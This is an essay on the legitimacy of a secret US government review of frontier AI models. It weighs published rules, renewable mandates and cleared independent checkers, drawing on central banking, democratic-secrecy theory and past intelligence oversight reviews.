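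The authorities did not avoid panic. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that rattled markets. In *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026), experts said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. Vagueness probably did some of the damage, though someone who favours secrecy could argue that this is what happens when frightening news gets out. Anthropic had just said it was "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics behind two of the new standards (quoted in Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*), and for the next three days the public had an official warning about unnamed weaknesses. A reader could easily have concluded that the weaknesses were in the new standards and put off the upgrade the NSA wanted.

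Reports also differ on whether all the companies paused. VandeHei writes that this is unclear, but Reuters reported the same day that they had, according to *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026). Its sources said that Anthropic had held off since October and that Google's work had stopped in November. On 30 November, The Information had reported that OpenAI had paused, but it is not clear when that pause began. The *New York Times* described less than a full stop, with the NSA wanting any further research confined to a small team that coordinated with it, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026).

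Together, the reports suggest that all three companies had largely stopped by the end of November and that some work may have continued with the NSA's knowledge. But the accounts rely on unnamed sources, and there is no public sign that anyone independent checked. If the dates are right, the first pause came months after the first private conversations.

No one can say what the pause prevented, either. In their joint statement, the companies cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, which is odd because the companies had reportedly just agreed to slow down. The public record does not show whether the pause only delayed adversaries a little, as her view suggests, or kept a code-breaking method out of Chinese hands.

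VandeHei gives the least detail for his most striking claim, that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models." He does not say which models, or what was wrong with them. He compares the NSA's role to a secret regulatory regime, though in July the White House had denied approving releases at all. Readers can't tell whether the reviewers kept dangerous products off the market or held up harmless ones.

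### Inflation targets and bank examiners

People who defend unelected experts often point to central banks. In *Unelected Power* (2018), Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, argues that a democracy should give so much power to officials whom voters cannot remove only where the goal is clear, society's preferences about it are fairly settled, and politicians would struggle to keep their promises. The officials should not have to make big choices about who gains and who loses, and the legislature must be able to monitor how the arrangement works.

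Monetary policy meets these tests fairly well. The British government gives the Bank of England an inflation target of 2 per cent, and the national statistics office, not the Bank, publishes the inflation rate each month. If the rate is more than one percentage point above or below the target, the governor has to write an open letter to the finance minister explaining why. When inflation passed 11 per cent in October 2022, anyone could see from public figures that the Bank had missed its target.

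Many central banks also supervise commercial banks, however, and that job is much closer to an AI overseer's. Bank examiners read a bank's books in confidence and press its managers to fix the problems they find. If they do well, the bank doesn't collapse, and outsiders cannot tell whether it would have collapsed without them. The public mostly notices supervisors when a bank fails, as Silicon Valley Bank did in 2023. So the trust a central bank earns by controlling inflation does not carry over to an AI overseer, and arguably not even to the central bank's own examiners.

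Tucker would keep supervisors independent of ministers, but he wants elected politicians to help set a standard of resilience, meaning how bad a shock the financial system should be able to survive. Supervisors can then test banks against an imagined recession and publish the results. The US Federal Reserve did this in May 2009, when it announced that ten of the nineteen largest American banks needed about $75 billion more capital between them. People can see whether banks meet a standard that officials set beforehand, even though nobody can observe a crash that did not happen.

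| Task | Goal | Standard set in advance | Who can see whether officials met it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monetary policy | Stable prices | A published inflation target | Anyone |
| Bank supervision | Banks that survive a shock | Capital rules and stress-test scenarios | Anyone, for published stress tests; insiders only, for examiners' findings |
| US review of frontier AI | Fewer dangerous cyber capabilities in the wrong hands | None that the public knows of | The reviewers and, for their own models, the companies |

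Results can therefore justify a secret overseer only if the goal is agreed, the standard is set in advance, and someone can see whether the overseer met it.

Although hardly anyone wants a catastrophe, agreeing on the goal can be hard when an overseer has two missions, because it can succeed at one by neglecting the other. The NSA both breaks codes and protects them, so a weakness in encryption is a danger it should help to remove and also a tool it might like to keep. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026) reports that the agency is considering sweeping restrictions on AI companies' cryptography research. According to Faisal, who relays Reuters' account, the proposals would require security clearances for sensitive code-breaking work and give the NSA a first look at significant findings. There is no public evidence that the agency has exploited anything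 the companies told it.

Without a standard set in advance, officials can decide afterwards what counts as success. The classified threshold in the executive order determines which models the government reviews, not how safe a model must be when the review ends, so it does not solve this problem. In the encryption episode, the public knew of no rule for how long officials could keep a weakness secret before warning the people who relied on the encryption. Officials can publish such a rule without revealing any weakness. In 2017, for example, the White House published the criteria that agencies use to decide whether to disclose software flaws they find.

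Someone other than the overseer also has to be able to check the results. The only people known to have seen enough to judge the encryption episode work for the government or the AI companies. The government and the companies had both helped decide what the public would hear, and both had good reason to be pleased with how it went.

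## The case that only a public mandate and public rules can justify one

People who accept a secret overseer because of its results do so on faith, since they have not seen those results. Even after the encryption episode, outsiders cannot tell what the months of silence achieved. The rival view is that people should accept such a body only for reasons they can check. If the government publishes the body's mandate and rules, people can check who gave it its powers and what it must do.

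The law professor Mark Chinen (2009), in *Secrecy and Democratic Decisions*, connects this view to consent. People are bound by a collective decision only if they have in some meaningful way agreed to be, and agreement won by withholding relevant information does not really count. One of his examples is the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Bush administration argued beforehand, partly from classified intelligence, that Saddam Hussein was developing weapons of mass destruction and was associated with the terrorists who had attacked the United States. The public could not examine the intelligence, and both claims turned out to be wrong.

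In its modest form, this view holds that a secret overseer has no right to be obeyed without a public mandate and public rules, however good its work. The ambitious form, which is much harder to defend, adds that the mandate and rules are enough to give it that right, even if nobody outside ever learns how well the overseer performs.

### Thompson's test for keeping a secret

*Democratic Secrecy* (Thompson, 1999), an essay by the political theorist Dennis Thompson, is about a dilemma. Citizens ought to judge what their government does, but some policies stop working once citizens can examine them. Undercover policing, for example, fails if the police reveal where their officers are.

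Thompson's answer is to debate the secrecy in public while keeping the secret. In *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy*, Mokrosinska (2018) finds two conditions in the essay. The secrecy must be necessary, and there must be "second order publicity about first order secrecy". The first-order secret is what the government hides, and the second-order question is whether to hide it and under what rules. A tax office, for instance, may keep secret the formula it uses to pick returns for audit. But the public should know that the formula exists, why it is secret and who can change it, and should have had a chance to object.

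The idea has roots in Kant, who held that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its maxim, the principle behind it, could not survive being made public. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the test applies to the maxim, not the act, so particular acts can still be kept secret. But the test is hypothetical, and an official can run it alone. Mokrosinska sees a similar hypothetical appeal in Thompson's remark that citizens might well consent to some secret policies if they had the opportunity. Officials find it easy to believe that people would agree with them, so an actual debate about the rules, in which people can say no, is a better safeguard.

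Mokrosinska is more permissive than Thompson. She argues that people disagree about how much they need to know, that democratic law has to settle the disagreement, and that a freedom-of-information act therefore creates a legitimate area of secrecy as well as a right to information. She cites a 2013 judgment against Serbia, whose intelligence agency had refused to give a Belgrade group information about its surveillance. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation largely because the agency had defied an order from Serbia's own information commissioner. In *Why states have no right to privacy*, Mokrosinska (2018) adds that a democratic state's right to rule includes a right to keep secrets but not a right to privacy, because a government's affairs, unlike private matters, are always its citizens' business.

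The White House could use part of this argument, since voters elected the president. But on Mokrosinska's account the law determines what officials may withhold, and U.S. law includes the Freedom of Information Act, under which Protect Democracy is suing. Even on this view, an office needs a legal exemption to withhold an unclassified framework.

Thompson's test also has a weakness. A legislature could openly debate and pass a rule that keeps everything about AI testing secret forever. Only the condition of necessity would rule that out, and necessity is hard to judge in general. Chinen thinks democratic principles give only rough guidance about when to keep secrets. The guidance is more useful when applied to one kind of information at a time.

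### What it would cost to publish each layer of the US review

The top layer is the legal mandate. Executive Order 14409 is already public, so its text poses no further security risk. Passing a statute instead would add little risk, because Congress has long written laws for intelligence agencies without revealing their operations. It would take time and bargaining, but it would also produce hearings and a recorded vote, neither of which a president needs to sign an order.

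The next layer is the definition of a covered frontier model, which has a verbal part and a numerical part. Publishing the verbal part would reveal almost nothing new. Axios printed an outline in August, and several companies have read the document, so a foreign intelligence service could probably get the wording. The numerical threshold is more sensitive because a developer could train a model to score just below it. But the order lets developers ask whether a model is covered, and a developer that asks about several models will learn roughly where the threshold is. Secrecy therefore hides the threshold less well from the participating companies than from everyone else.

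The main drawback of publishing the test criteria is that adversaries could use them to work out which attacks the government can and cannot detect. Hickok (2026), a critic of the framework, accepts in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that a classified benchmark prevents this. That is a good reason to hide the test questions, but a weaker one to hide what kinds of danger the testers look for or how bad a result has to be before they ask for a delay. A driving examiner can publish the list of manoeuvres and the number of faults that means a fail without giving out the route. A detailed list of what the testers look for would still show what they ignore, so the government might reasonably publish only broad headings.

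Single decisions are harder to disclose. If officials announced that they had held back a named model, thieves would know whose servers to break into, and rivals would know that a certain kind of discovery was possible. In the encryption episode, if officials had announced in September that they wanted a pause in certain mathematics, other governments would have known where to look. Schmidt and Wood describe a similar worry at the European Stability Mechanism, the eurozone's rescue fund, which is deliberately opaque because news of its dealings could alert markets and hurt the countries it is trying to help. But disclosure usually becomes less harmful with time, for example once software makers have repaired a flaw. A delay could pass Thompson's test if a public rule fixed its length.

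The bottom level is the raw findings, such as working attack code and transcripts of a model breaking into a network. Publishing these could directly help attackers, and hardly anyone proposes it. The public needs only the rules for who may see the findings and how long the government keeps them.

The administration has published the order but withheld the wording of the definition and the broad criteria, both of which it could publish at little risk. The public had no part in the decision to withhold them. The framework fails Thompson's test on two layers where it could easily pass.

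### The critics of 2026

Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the secrecy defeats the purpose of testing. He says people want the government to evaluate AI models for a second opinion on whether a developer's safety claims are sound. A "black box" cannot provide that, he argues, because outsiders don't know who the evaluators are or whether their assumptions make sense. He adds that the secrecy may lead people to suspect cronyism when officials let a model through and a political grudge when they hold one back, as they did with Anthropic's models in June.

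Londoño accepts that some details should stay classified, but he would protect them with targeted restrictions and publish the definitions and criteria. He also asks whether a developer that made a false safety claim would still be liable for the damage if the government had approved the model. This should be settled before an accident, and a company's customers can't learn the answer if it is in a document they aren't allowed to read.

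He goes too far in concluding that a framework which raises more questions than it answers is worse than none. If a secret test leads a company to repair a dangerous flaw, people are safer even though nobody feels reassured. He would be right if the tests were poor and people still took each release as a sign that the model had passed. The public cannot tell whether this is happening, and that is a fair complaint.

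Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, wrote two weeks after Trump signed the order, before the framework existed. She objects that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. She contrasts it with drug approvals, vehicle safety and environmental permits, where the government publishes criteria, invites comment, or keeps records that courts and journalists can eventually see. The comparison works for criteria and procedures but less well for findings, because published findings about an AI system could help someone make a weapon, which a published drug trial rarely does. Hickok also doubts that many foreign governments will trust the NSA to certify AI systems for their use. Those governments have no vote in American elections, so an American mandate would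 do little to win their trust, but they could read published rules.

Protect Democracy objects mainly on grounds of law and timing. Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026), filed with its lawsuit, says that the executive branch has been deciding who may release advanced models, and on what terms, "without any apparent statutory authorization". It adds that California's legislators faced votes on AI standards without having seen the federal framework, and that investors were making irreversible commitments under rules they could not see. The legal point is a litigant's claim and open to dispute. Officials don't normally need a statute to ask a company for voluntary help, although they do need authority to compel it. The point about California is stronger, because legislators can't use information disclosed after they vote.

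Forlini reported that Chris McGuire, who studies China and emerging technology at the Council on Foreign Relations, called the decision to withhold the framework "baffling". He said "secret, voluntary rules" were no way to regulate the world's most important technology. His objection to "voluntary" suggests he wants firmer regulation, whereas Londoño fears the scheme could become as prescriptive as a licensing regime. People who disagree about how much power the overseer should have can still agree that its rules should be public.

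### What good procedure cannot do

If the administration gave in and published everything except the test questions and findings, people would know what the testers were supposed to look for and who was responsible for each decision. But they still wouldn't know whether the testers were good at their job.

Vivien Schmidt's work on the European Union suggests that this gap matters. In *Is There a Deficit of Throughput Legitimacy in the EU?*, Schmidt (2019) argues that good results may make up for weak participation, and that strong participation may lead people to accept a policy that works badly. But she argues that even the best process cannot make up for bad results or a lack of participation, while a bad process can discredit both the results and the participation. Her main example is the European Commission under Jacques Santer, which resigned in 1999 over charges of nepotism and abusive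 contracting. The scandal obscured the Commission's achievements, such as its work on enlarging the Union, and gave the Union's opponents fresh evidence that it was undemocratic.

If Schmidt is right, the ambitious form of the argument fails. An overseer that followed excellent public rules and then missed the capability behind a major attack could not expect those rules to preserve its legitimacy. The modest form does better, because a corrupt or biased process could destroy the legitimacy of even an effective overseer. Schmidt also holds that procedure is indispensable where voters are remote from an organisation's work and its results are uncertain in the short term, and both conditions apply to an AI overseer.

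Schmidt's asymmetry is partly a claim about what people will tolerate. When she first set it out, she wrote that theorists would have a hard time persuading the public that good process offsets bad policy. That is probably true, but it concerns sociological legitimacy. It doesn't settle whether an overseer that fails despite good procedures deserves to lose its authority, which presumably depends on whether anyone could have done better.

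In *The limits of proceduralism*, Jens Steffek (2019) doubts that procedure is a separate source of legitimacy. He argues that throughput legitimacy, the kind said to come from procedure, has "fuzzy borders" and lends itself to "apologetic uses" as a standard tailored to technocratic bodies. According to Schmidt and Wood, he sees it as a mixture of input and output legitimacy with the moral force of neither, and he wonders whether popular discontent with the European Union is really about procedure. The worry for AI is that the NSA could publish flow charts and hold consultations, and critics would end up arguing about the length of the comment period instead of whether a spy agency should oversee AI.

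Schmidt and Wood reply that they never meant procedure to stand alone, and that it complements results and participation without replacing them. This is a fair defence of the concept, but they largely concede the point about a secret overseer, which would have to rely mostly on procedure because the public cannot see its results and participates little in its work.

Procedure seems to have some value of its own in a courtroom. A worker who loses at an employment tribunal has reason to want a hearing even if a computer could reach the same verdicts without one. But she is a party to her case, while members of the public are not parties to the review of an AI model, where the company gets the hearing. For everyone else, good procedures are mostly a sign that the results may be good or that elected politicians are in control, so Steffek's doubt is stronger here than it would be in a court. That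 doubt does not weaken the demand for a public mandate, which rests on consent.

### When watching officials makes their decisions worse

Publication could also change how the overseer behaves. *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) distinguishes two reasons for secrecy. One is that outsiders such as hostile states would exploit the information. The other is that an official who knows people are watching may try to look competent instead of using what she knows, which could happen even if a country had no enemies.

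Prat's abstract example can be applied to an official who must decide whether to hold back an AI model or release it. The right decision is to hold back dangerous models and release harmless ones. Half of all models are dangerous and the rest are harmless. Half of all officials are able, but nobody, including the official herself, knows whether she is. She runs a private test on the model. If she is not able, the result is right half the time. If she is able, she always recognises a dangerous model, but her result for a harmless one is still right only half the time. She cares only about her reputation, which is how likely the public thinks she is to be able.

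Suppose the public learns only whether an official's decision was right. Able officials who follow their tests are right three times in four, and poor ones half the time. A success therefore raises the public's estimate of the probability that she is able from 1/2 to 3/5, and a failure lowers it. To protect her reputation, she has to be right as often as possible, so she follows her test. Across all officials, 5/8 of decisions are correct.

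Now suppose the public also sees the decision itself, and can therefore work out whether the model was dangerous. If officials follow their tests, the public will judge them like this:

| Decision | Model proves dangerous | Model proves harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Held back | 2/3 chance that the official is able | 1/2 |
| Released | 0, because an able official never misses a dangerous model | 1/2 |

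Holding a model back never looks worse than releasing it and sometimes looks far better, so all officials hold the model back, even when their tests indicate that it is harmless. The public understands this and cannot tell from these decisions which officials are competent. Because the officials decide the same way whatever their tests show, they are right only half the time.

The incentive is just as clear if the public sees the decision but never learns the outcome, which is closer to an AI overseer's position. If people believed that officials followed their tests, they would think an official who held a model back had a 3/5 chance of being able, and one who released it a 1/3 chance. Nobody would ever find out if an official ignored her test. Prat concludes that only the fear of failure deters this conformity, so the less the public can see of the consequences, the less it can safely see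 of the decisions.

The damage arises when one test result reflects much better on the official than the other. In the version where the public sees both decisions and outcomes, the damage disappears if able officials also recognise harmless models at least three times in four. Officials then follow their tests, and publishing their decisions helps the public judge them. It would therefore help if testers became good at clearing safe models as well as catching dangerous ones.

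Prat offers only suggestive evidence from practice. An earlier study of American investment found that pension funds, whose professional clients question managers about their strategy, did worse than mutual funds, whose investors mostly look at yearly returns. That fits Prat's model, but the two kinds of fund differ in other ways.

Prat's model is a weaker argument for secrecy than it may seem, because hiding decisions helps in his example when the public still sees the outcomes. If the public sees neither, the official's reputation stays at 1/2 whatever she does, and she has no selfish reason to read her test results. The model also assumes that she has no friends to favour and no use for a weakness in encryption. Real officials might have either motive, and secrecy would also protect those who acted on it.

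In *Costly transparency*, Fox and Van Weelden show that even making outcomes visible can leave the public worse off when one kind of mistake does much more harm than the other. Suppose a model is 90 per cent likely to be harmless but could cause a disaster if it is not. Holding it back may be wise, but an official who wants a record of being right will release it, because she will probably look correct.

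### Publishing rules and renewing the mandate

Prat's objection applies to publishing decisions, which the case for public rules does not require. Suppose people know that the testers look for attacks on power grids, that two named offices must agree before officials ask a company to delay, and that the reasons come out after a year. An official still can't impress anyone this week by holding back a harmless model, because nobody will hear about it yet. Publishing the rules would amount to publishing the decisions only if the rules were so mechanical that outsiders could work out each decision from them.

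Prat's model also supports delaying disclosure. He notes that Sweden, which has the oldest freedom-of-information law, gives citizens no right to information about a public decision until the government has carried it out. By the time the working papers appear, voters have begun to see the consequences. For AI, delay would help most where the consequences become visible, as when a released model turns out to be easy to misuse. It would help much less if officials held a model back, since nobody would find out what it might have done.

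A mandate can be withdrawn even when an overseer's results are secret. If Congress grants the overseer's powers for a few years at a time, they end unless members vote to renew them, so opponents have real leverage without seeing any secrets. According to Protect Democracy, GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software flaws, already relies on a temporary law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that share information about threats. Congress made the act last ten years. It lapsed in September 2025, came back after a six-week gap, and has since continued on short extensions. A senior official has said that without renewal the clearinghouse would be "fundamentally challenged".

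The secret review of frontier models has no such deadline. Congress did not create it and never has to vote on it, although a later president could revoke the order. The 2015 act shows that a renewal vote can have little to do with performance. Its text does not specifically mention AI, and the senator whose committee handles it has refused to let it advance without policy changes on unrelated matters. Members also don't know which companies have joined the clearinghouse or on what terms. Publishing the terms would let them see what they were authorising, but they would need a report from someone who had seen the clearinghouse's work to learn whether it was finding flaws that mattered.

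## The case for cleared checkers who see the results on the public's behalf

Members of Congress could get such a report from a cleared checker, whose job is much like a company auditor's. An auditor reads contracts and invoices that the company would never show its competitors, then publishes a short opinion on whether the accounts are fair. Shareholders who have never seen an invoice can rely on that opinion if they trust the auditor.

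### How a checker could vouch for secret results

The overseer gives the checker the records behind its claimed successes. The checker tests each claim against the records, then publishes a verdict and as much of the reasoning as security allows. The public has to trust the checker instead of the overseer, which is easier if the checker gains nothing from the overseer's success and if its members come from rival parties and would readily contradict each other.

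Neither a checker nor the overseer can observe what would have happened without the overseer. But a checker can check whether the overseer supplied anything that other people did not already have. Suppose the government's testers report a dangerous flaw in an AI model in May, and the company's own engineers logged the same flaw in April. A checker could see from the dates in the two sets of files that the testers deserve little credit, without knowing whether anyone would have exploited the flaw.

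How much a checker's approval should reassure people depends on how readily it approves. If it would approve nine in ten overseers that work and three in ten that don't, its approval is three times as probable when the overseer works, which statisticians call a likelihood ratio of three. Someone who gave the overseer an even chance of working should raise that to 75 per cent after the approval. If the checker would approve nine in ten overseers of either kind, the ratio is one and its approval should not change anyone's estimate. It therefore matters a good deal whether real checkers with real access have ever refused approval.

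### The 54 plots

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked documents revealing two of the agency's surveillance programmes. Under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, the NSA collected records of most Americans' phone calls, including the numbers and times but not what anyone said. Under Section 702 of the main foreign-surveillance law, it collected the emails and calls of particular foreigners abroad. Officials cited the same figure in defence of both programmes.

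Keith Alexander, then the NSA's director, gave the official version in a late June speech, *Remarks by GEN Keith Alexander* (2013). He said the agency had given Congress a list of 54 cases in which the programmes "contributed to our understanding" and often helped to disrupt terrorist plots. Forty-two cases involved disrupted plots, and 12 involved material support for terrorism, such as sending money. Thirteen had a link to the United States. Phone records had played a part in 12 cases and Section 702 in 53. This account was fairly careful, but a few minutes later he told the same audience, "We have defended the nation 54 times".

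ProPublica's *Claim on Attacks Thwarted by NSA Spreads Despite Lack of Evidence* (2013) traces how the claim grew as it spread through a slide that read "54 ATTACKS THWARTED", speeches in the House and several news organisations. One congressman told constituents that the phone records had interrupted 54 plots inside the United States, more than four times the number of cases with any American link. The list was classified, so his constituents could not correct him.

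Senator Patrick Leahy, who had read the list, got Alexander to agree at an October hearing that the 54 cases were not all plots and that only 13 had a link to the United States. Alexander also conceded that the phone database had foiled only one plot or perhaps two, according to The Washington Times (2013).

A fuller check came from the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency with five members. The president appoints them, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same party. A week after the first leak, thirteen senators asked the board for a report that the public could read. Its members saw classified files, questioned intelligence officials, and went through the 12 phone-record cases one by one. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014), published that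 January, sorted them by what the records had contributed. Some cases appear in more than one row:

| What the phone records did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Showed that a foreign suspect or plot had no American contacts | 5 |
| Added or confirmed details about known suspects or plots | 7 |
| Helped investigators to rank urgent leads quickly | 4 |
| Identified an unknown suspect | 1, arguably |
| Revealed that a known suspect had entered the country | 0 |
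| Led directly to the discovery of a plot | 0 |
| Contributed directly to the disruption of a plot | 0 |

The board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. The single suspect in the fourth row had sent money to a foreign terrorist group but was not planning an attack, and the FBI might well have found him without the programme.

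The board's review of one famous case shows what access to the files can add. In September 2009 the NSA intercepted emails to an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan from someone in the United States who urgently wanted advice on mixing explosives. The FBI identified the sender as Najibullah Zazi, who lived near Denver, and followed him to New York, where he planned to bomb the subway. Alexander had called the case a success for both programmes. The board found that the emails came from Section 702 surveillance, and that the phone records had only corroborated information about a conspirator whom investigators already knew and arrested months after the plot failed.

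In July 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board published its report on Section 702, which was much more favourable. Most of the cases it examined came from the same list of 54. The board found that Section 702 had provided the first lead to unknown terrorists or plots in about thirty cases and had supported an investigation already under way in about twenty. A rough count gave well over a hundred arrests. About forty of the cases involved only foreign plots and operatives, so they perhaps did less for the average American's safety than the speeches implied, but the successes were real.

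Outsiders can still dispute this. ProPublica cites an Associated Press finding that the FBI could already monitor email accounts like the courier's under older law. The board's partial answer was that the older procedure might have worked in some cases, but it was slower and would have limited how many people the government could watch.

Two of the five members also disagreed with the majority about the value of the phone records. Rachel Brand thought a preventive programme might not show its full value until the next large plot, so its record to date was a poor test. Elisebeth Collins Cook thought the majority gave too much weight to thwarted attacks and too little to helping investigators rule people out. Neither produced a case in which the records had stopped an attack. A reader with no clearance can therefore tell that the dispute was mostly about how much to give up for protection against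 a possible future attack, and can take a side.

### The CIA's twenty successes

After the attacks of September 2001, the CIA held suspected terrorists in secret prisons and subjected some of them to what it called enhanced interrogation, including waterboarding and up to 180 hours without sleep. It justified this to the White House, Congress and the public with examples of plots it said it had stopped and terrorists it said it had caught as a result. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, whose members have access to classified material, spent years comparing the examples with the CIA's records.

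The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Committee Study of the Central Intelligence Agency's Detention and Interrogation Program* (2014) examined 20 of the most prominent examples of successes that the CIA credited to harsh interrogation and found all of them "wrong in fundamental respects". In some, the success was unrelated to anything a detainee said during or after the harsh treatment. In the rest, the government already had the information from other sources, or the detainee had given it before the treatment began.

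The CIA disputed this. In its reply to the committee (CIA 2013), it maintained that all 20 examples supported its general claim that the interrogations had produced unique intelligence and saved lives. It judged its statements about 11 of the examples consistently accurate and admitted lesser errors in eight. For the remaining example, it acknowledged that it had said several times that detainees' information "helped stop" an attack on the American consulate in Karachi, when it should have said that the information revealed plotting and led the consulate to take more precautions. A short public statement (CIA 2014) said that most of the 20 "remain valid examples".

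The committee's verdict is weaker evidence than the board's. Its staff read more than six million pages but interviewed no CIA officers, because a criminal investigation was in progress and the agency would not compel its employees to appear. They relied on transcripts of earlier interviews instead. Republican senators took no part in the work, and six of the seven on the committee signed a dissent that said the programme had saved lives, according to the television station KEYT. A voter who trusts only one party might understandably believe that party's version.

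But the CIA's concessions don't depend on trusting the committee. The agency agreed that it had never made a comprehensive, independent study of whether the techniques worked, and that the contractors who helped to design them had also helped to assess them. It had once told policymakers that the information was "otherwise unavailable". By 2013 it took no position on whether it could have got the information another way, and called the answer unknowable. That is a large retreat, and the agency might never have made it if nobody had opened the files. (Had the techniques worked, they would still have been brutal, and the committee's chair, Dianne Feinstein, considered them torture.)

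The study also shows that a person can have clearance and still check very little. From 2002 to 2007 Justice Department lawyers wrote opinions on the programme's legality that relied on the CIA's account of the treatment and its effectiveness, without verifying it. The committee found that account inaccurate in important ways. The lawyers knew much that the public did not, but all of it came from the agency they were advising.

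### Anderson's review of British bulk powers

In 2016 the British government wanted Parliament to pass a law on its intelligence agencies' "bulk" powers, which involve collecting data about large numbers of people, most of whom are of no interest to the agencies. Critics doubted that the powers were useful. The response was the *Bulk Powers Review* (2016) by David Anderson, a barrister who was then the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation.

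Anderson picked a small team with security clearance. They studied about 60 cases, read the agencies' internal documents about how useful the powers were, and questioned some 85 officials. The UK government said the team had considered whether other methods could have achieved the same result, which is roughly what the American board had asked. The team found that other methods would sometimes have worked but would often have been slower, more dangerous, more intrusive or less effective. Anderson concluded that the agencies had a proven operational case for three powers they already used: intercepting communications in bulk, acquiring records of communications in bulk, and holding large sets of personal data. He thought there was a case for the fourth, hacking equipment in bulk, but that it was not yet proven.

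Anderson did not dispute the American board's finding on phone records, but he thought it did not apply to the British power to acquire such records, partly because the two powers covered different kinds of data and served different purposes. Two checkers can therefore reach opposite verdicts on similar programmes without either being wrong, though a sceptic might fairly wonder whether Anderson was more lenient.

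The agencies chose the case studies, although Anderson notes that these went beyond the examples in the agencies' published case for the powers. A checker who sees only what the agency selects may learn that a power has worked without learning how often it has failed. The internal documents partly remedied this, because officials had written them for each other. The government published the report without redactions, so readers could at least follow the argument it set out.

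The civil-liberties group Liberty complained instead about who could serve on the review. Security clearance can take six months, and Anderson had only a fraction of that, so he was largely limited to people who already had clearance through current or recent ties to the state. Liberty also objected that the review tested whether the powers were useful, not whether they were necessary. The second complaint is about the review's terms of reference, but the first applies to nearly every cleared checker, because a state that vets everyone who may examine its secrets will tend to pick people it finds congenial.

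### How much the verdicts are worth

Of these reviews, the board's two reports are the best evidence that a cleared checker can be worth believing. The same five people examined cases from the same list in the same year, and found almost no value in one programme in their January report and a lot in the other in July. A board that automatically sided with the NSA, or that disliked all surveillance, as people might suspect of a body set up to protect privacy, would not have written both. Congress ended the bulk collection of phone records in 2015 and renewed Section 702 in 2018 and 2024. The board wasn't the only reason, but its findings gave members on both sides a better basis for argument than the number 54.

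Anderson's refusal to call the fourth power proven also counts in his favour, but less so, because he endorsed everything the agencies were already doing. The Senate committee rejected all 20 examples, so that study alone does not show that the committee could have accepted one.

A mixed record doesn't prove that a checker is accurate, because coin tosses would also approve some programmes and reject others. The board is more credible than that because it published its categories and reasons, explained the Zazi case in enough detail for others to test, and printed the dissents in the same volume.

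An AI overseer's checker could use the same method and count separately the cases in which government testers found a danger the developer had missed, confirmed one the developer knew about, or found nothing. The encryption episode would probably fall into the second group, since the companies seem to have made the discoveries themselves. A checker could also read the officials' correspondence from the summer of 2026 and report whether they used the months of silence to prepare a safer upgrade.

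### The public cannot see the checker's work either

Rahul Sagar, a political theorist, raises a deeper difficulty in *Secrets and Leaks* (2013). If a checker works in secret, the public cannot tell whether it is diligent, too sympathetic to the people it watches, or acting from partisan motives, so the public has to trust the checker just as it had to trust the overseer. Sagar sees this difficulty in relying on judges and legislators to police state secrecy, and concludes that leaks by insiders, though dangerous, are a necessary last resort. He would excuse them only under strict conditions, such as that they reveal serious wrongdoing and disclose no more than necessary.

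The history of the phone records gives him a lot of support. From 2006 a secret court approved the programme about every ninety days, and the government briefed congressional committees on it. The board had had enough members to operate since August 2012, and had made the law behind Section 702 a priority. Yet no checker published a verdict on whether the phone records were useful until a contractor broke the law and told newspapers about the programme.

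The secret checks caught some problems. Brand points out that the NSA had reported its own breaches of the rules to the court and corrected them before the leak. In his June speech, Alexander said the agency had closed a similar programme for email records in 2011 because it was not useful enough. Insiders could evidently judge whether a programme was useful, at least some of the time, but they didn't tell the public.

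Sagar is right about secret verdicts, but the argument is somewhat weaker when the checker publishes. Outsiders could read the board's reasoning, compare it with court records, and see how the dissenters and the NSA responded. They still need to trust the checker, but investors also need to trust auditors, and they rely on auditors' opinions every day. Leaks are also a worse backstop for AI than for surveillance. Defenders of a leaker who exposed a phone-records programme would say he mainly embarrassed the government, but someone who copied an AI overseer's test files might release working attacks on power grids.

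Some checkers know a great deal but are not allowed to disclose it. In 2011 Senator Ron Wyden, who sat on the intelligence committee, warned the Senate that Americans would be angry when they learned how the government had secretly interpreted the Patriot Act. He could not tell them the interpretation, and they learned it two years later from Edward Snowden's leaks. Senator Jay Rockefeller was in an even worse position in 2003. After a briefing on NSA surveillance, he handwrote a letter to the vice-president saying he could not evaluate the programme because security rules stopped him from consulting his staff or a lawyer. He kept a copy in a sealed envelope, but this did not help the public.

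The government may also control what a checker publishes. The board's phone-records report went through a classification review, which the board said did not affect its analysis. The Senate committee approved its study in December 2012, but the public waited two years for a summary, which came almost six years after the programme ended. The full text, more than 6,700 pages, remained classified. The committee's staff had to do their research in a building leased by the CIA, and in 2014 the agency's inspector general found that CIA officers had improperly searched the computers the staff used there.

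Checkers can also be understaffed. The board had a full-time chairman, four part-time members who could work no more than 60 days a year, and two permanent staff when it reviewed the phone records. Cook complained that the report had taken up all the staff's time. An AI overseer's checker would need people who can run tests on a frontier model, and AI companies pay such people extremely well.

A government that dislikes a checker can leave its seats empty. When Congress made the board independent in 2007, it ended the existing members' terms from January 2008, and the board had no members until August 2012. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed its three Democratic members, leaving one member, too few to issue a report as a board. The law gave members six-year terms but did not expressly require a president to have a reason for removing them. Two of the dismissed members sued. A federal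 judge ruled in their favour that May, but an appeals court put the ruling on hold in the summer while the government appealed.

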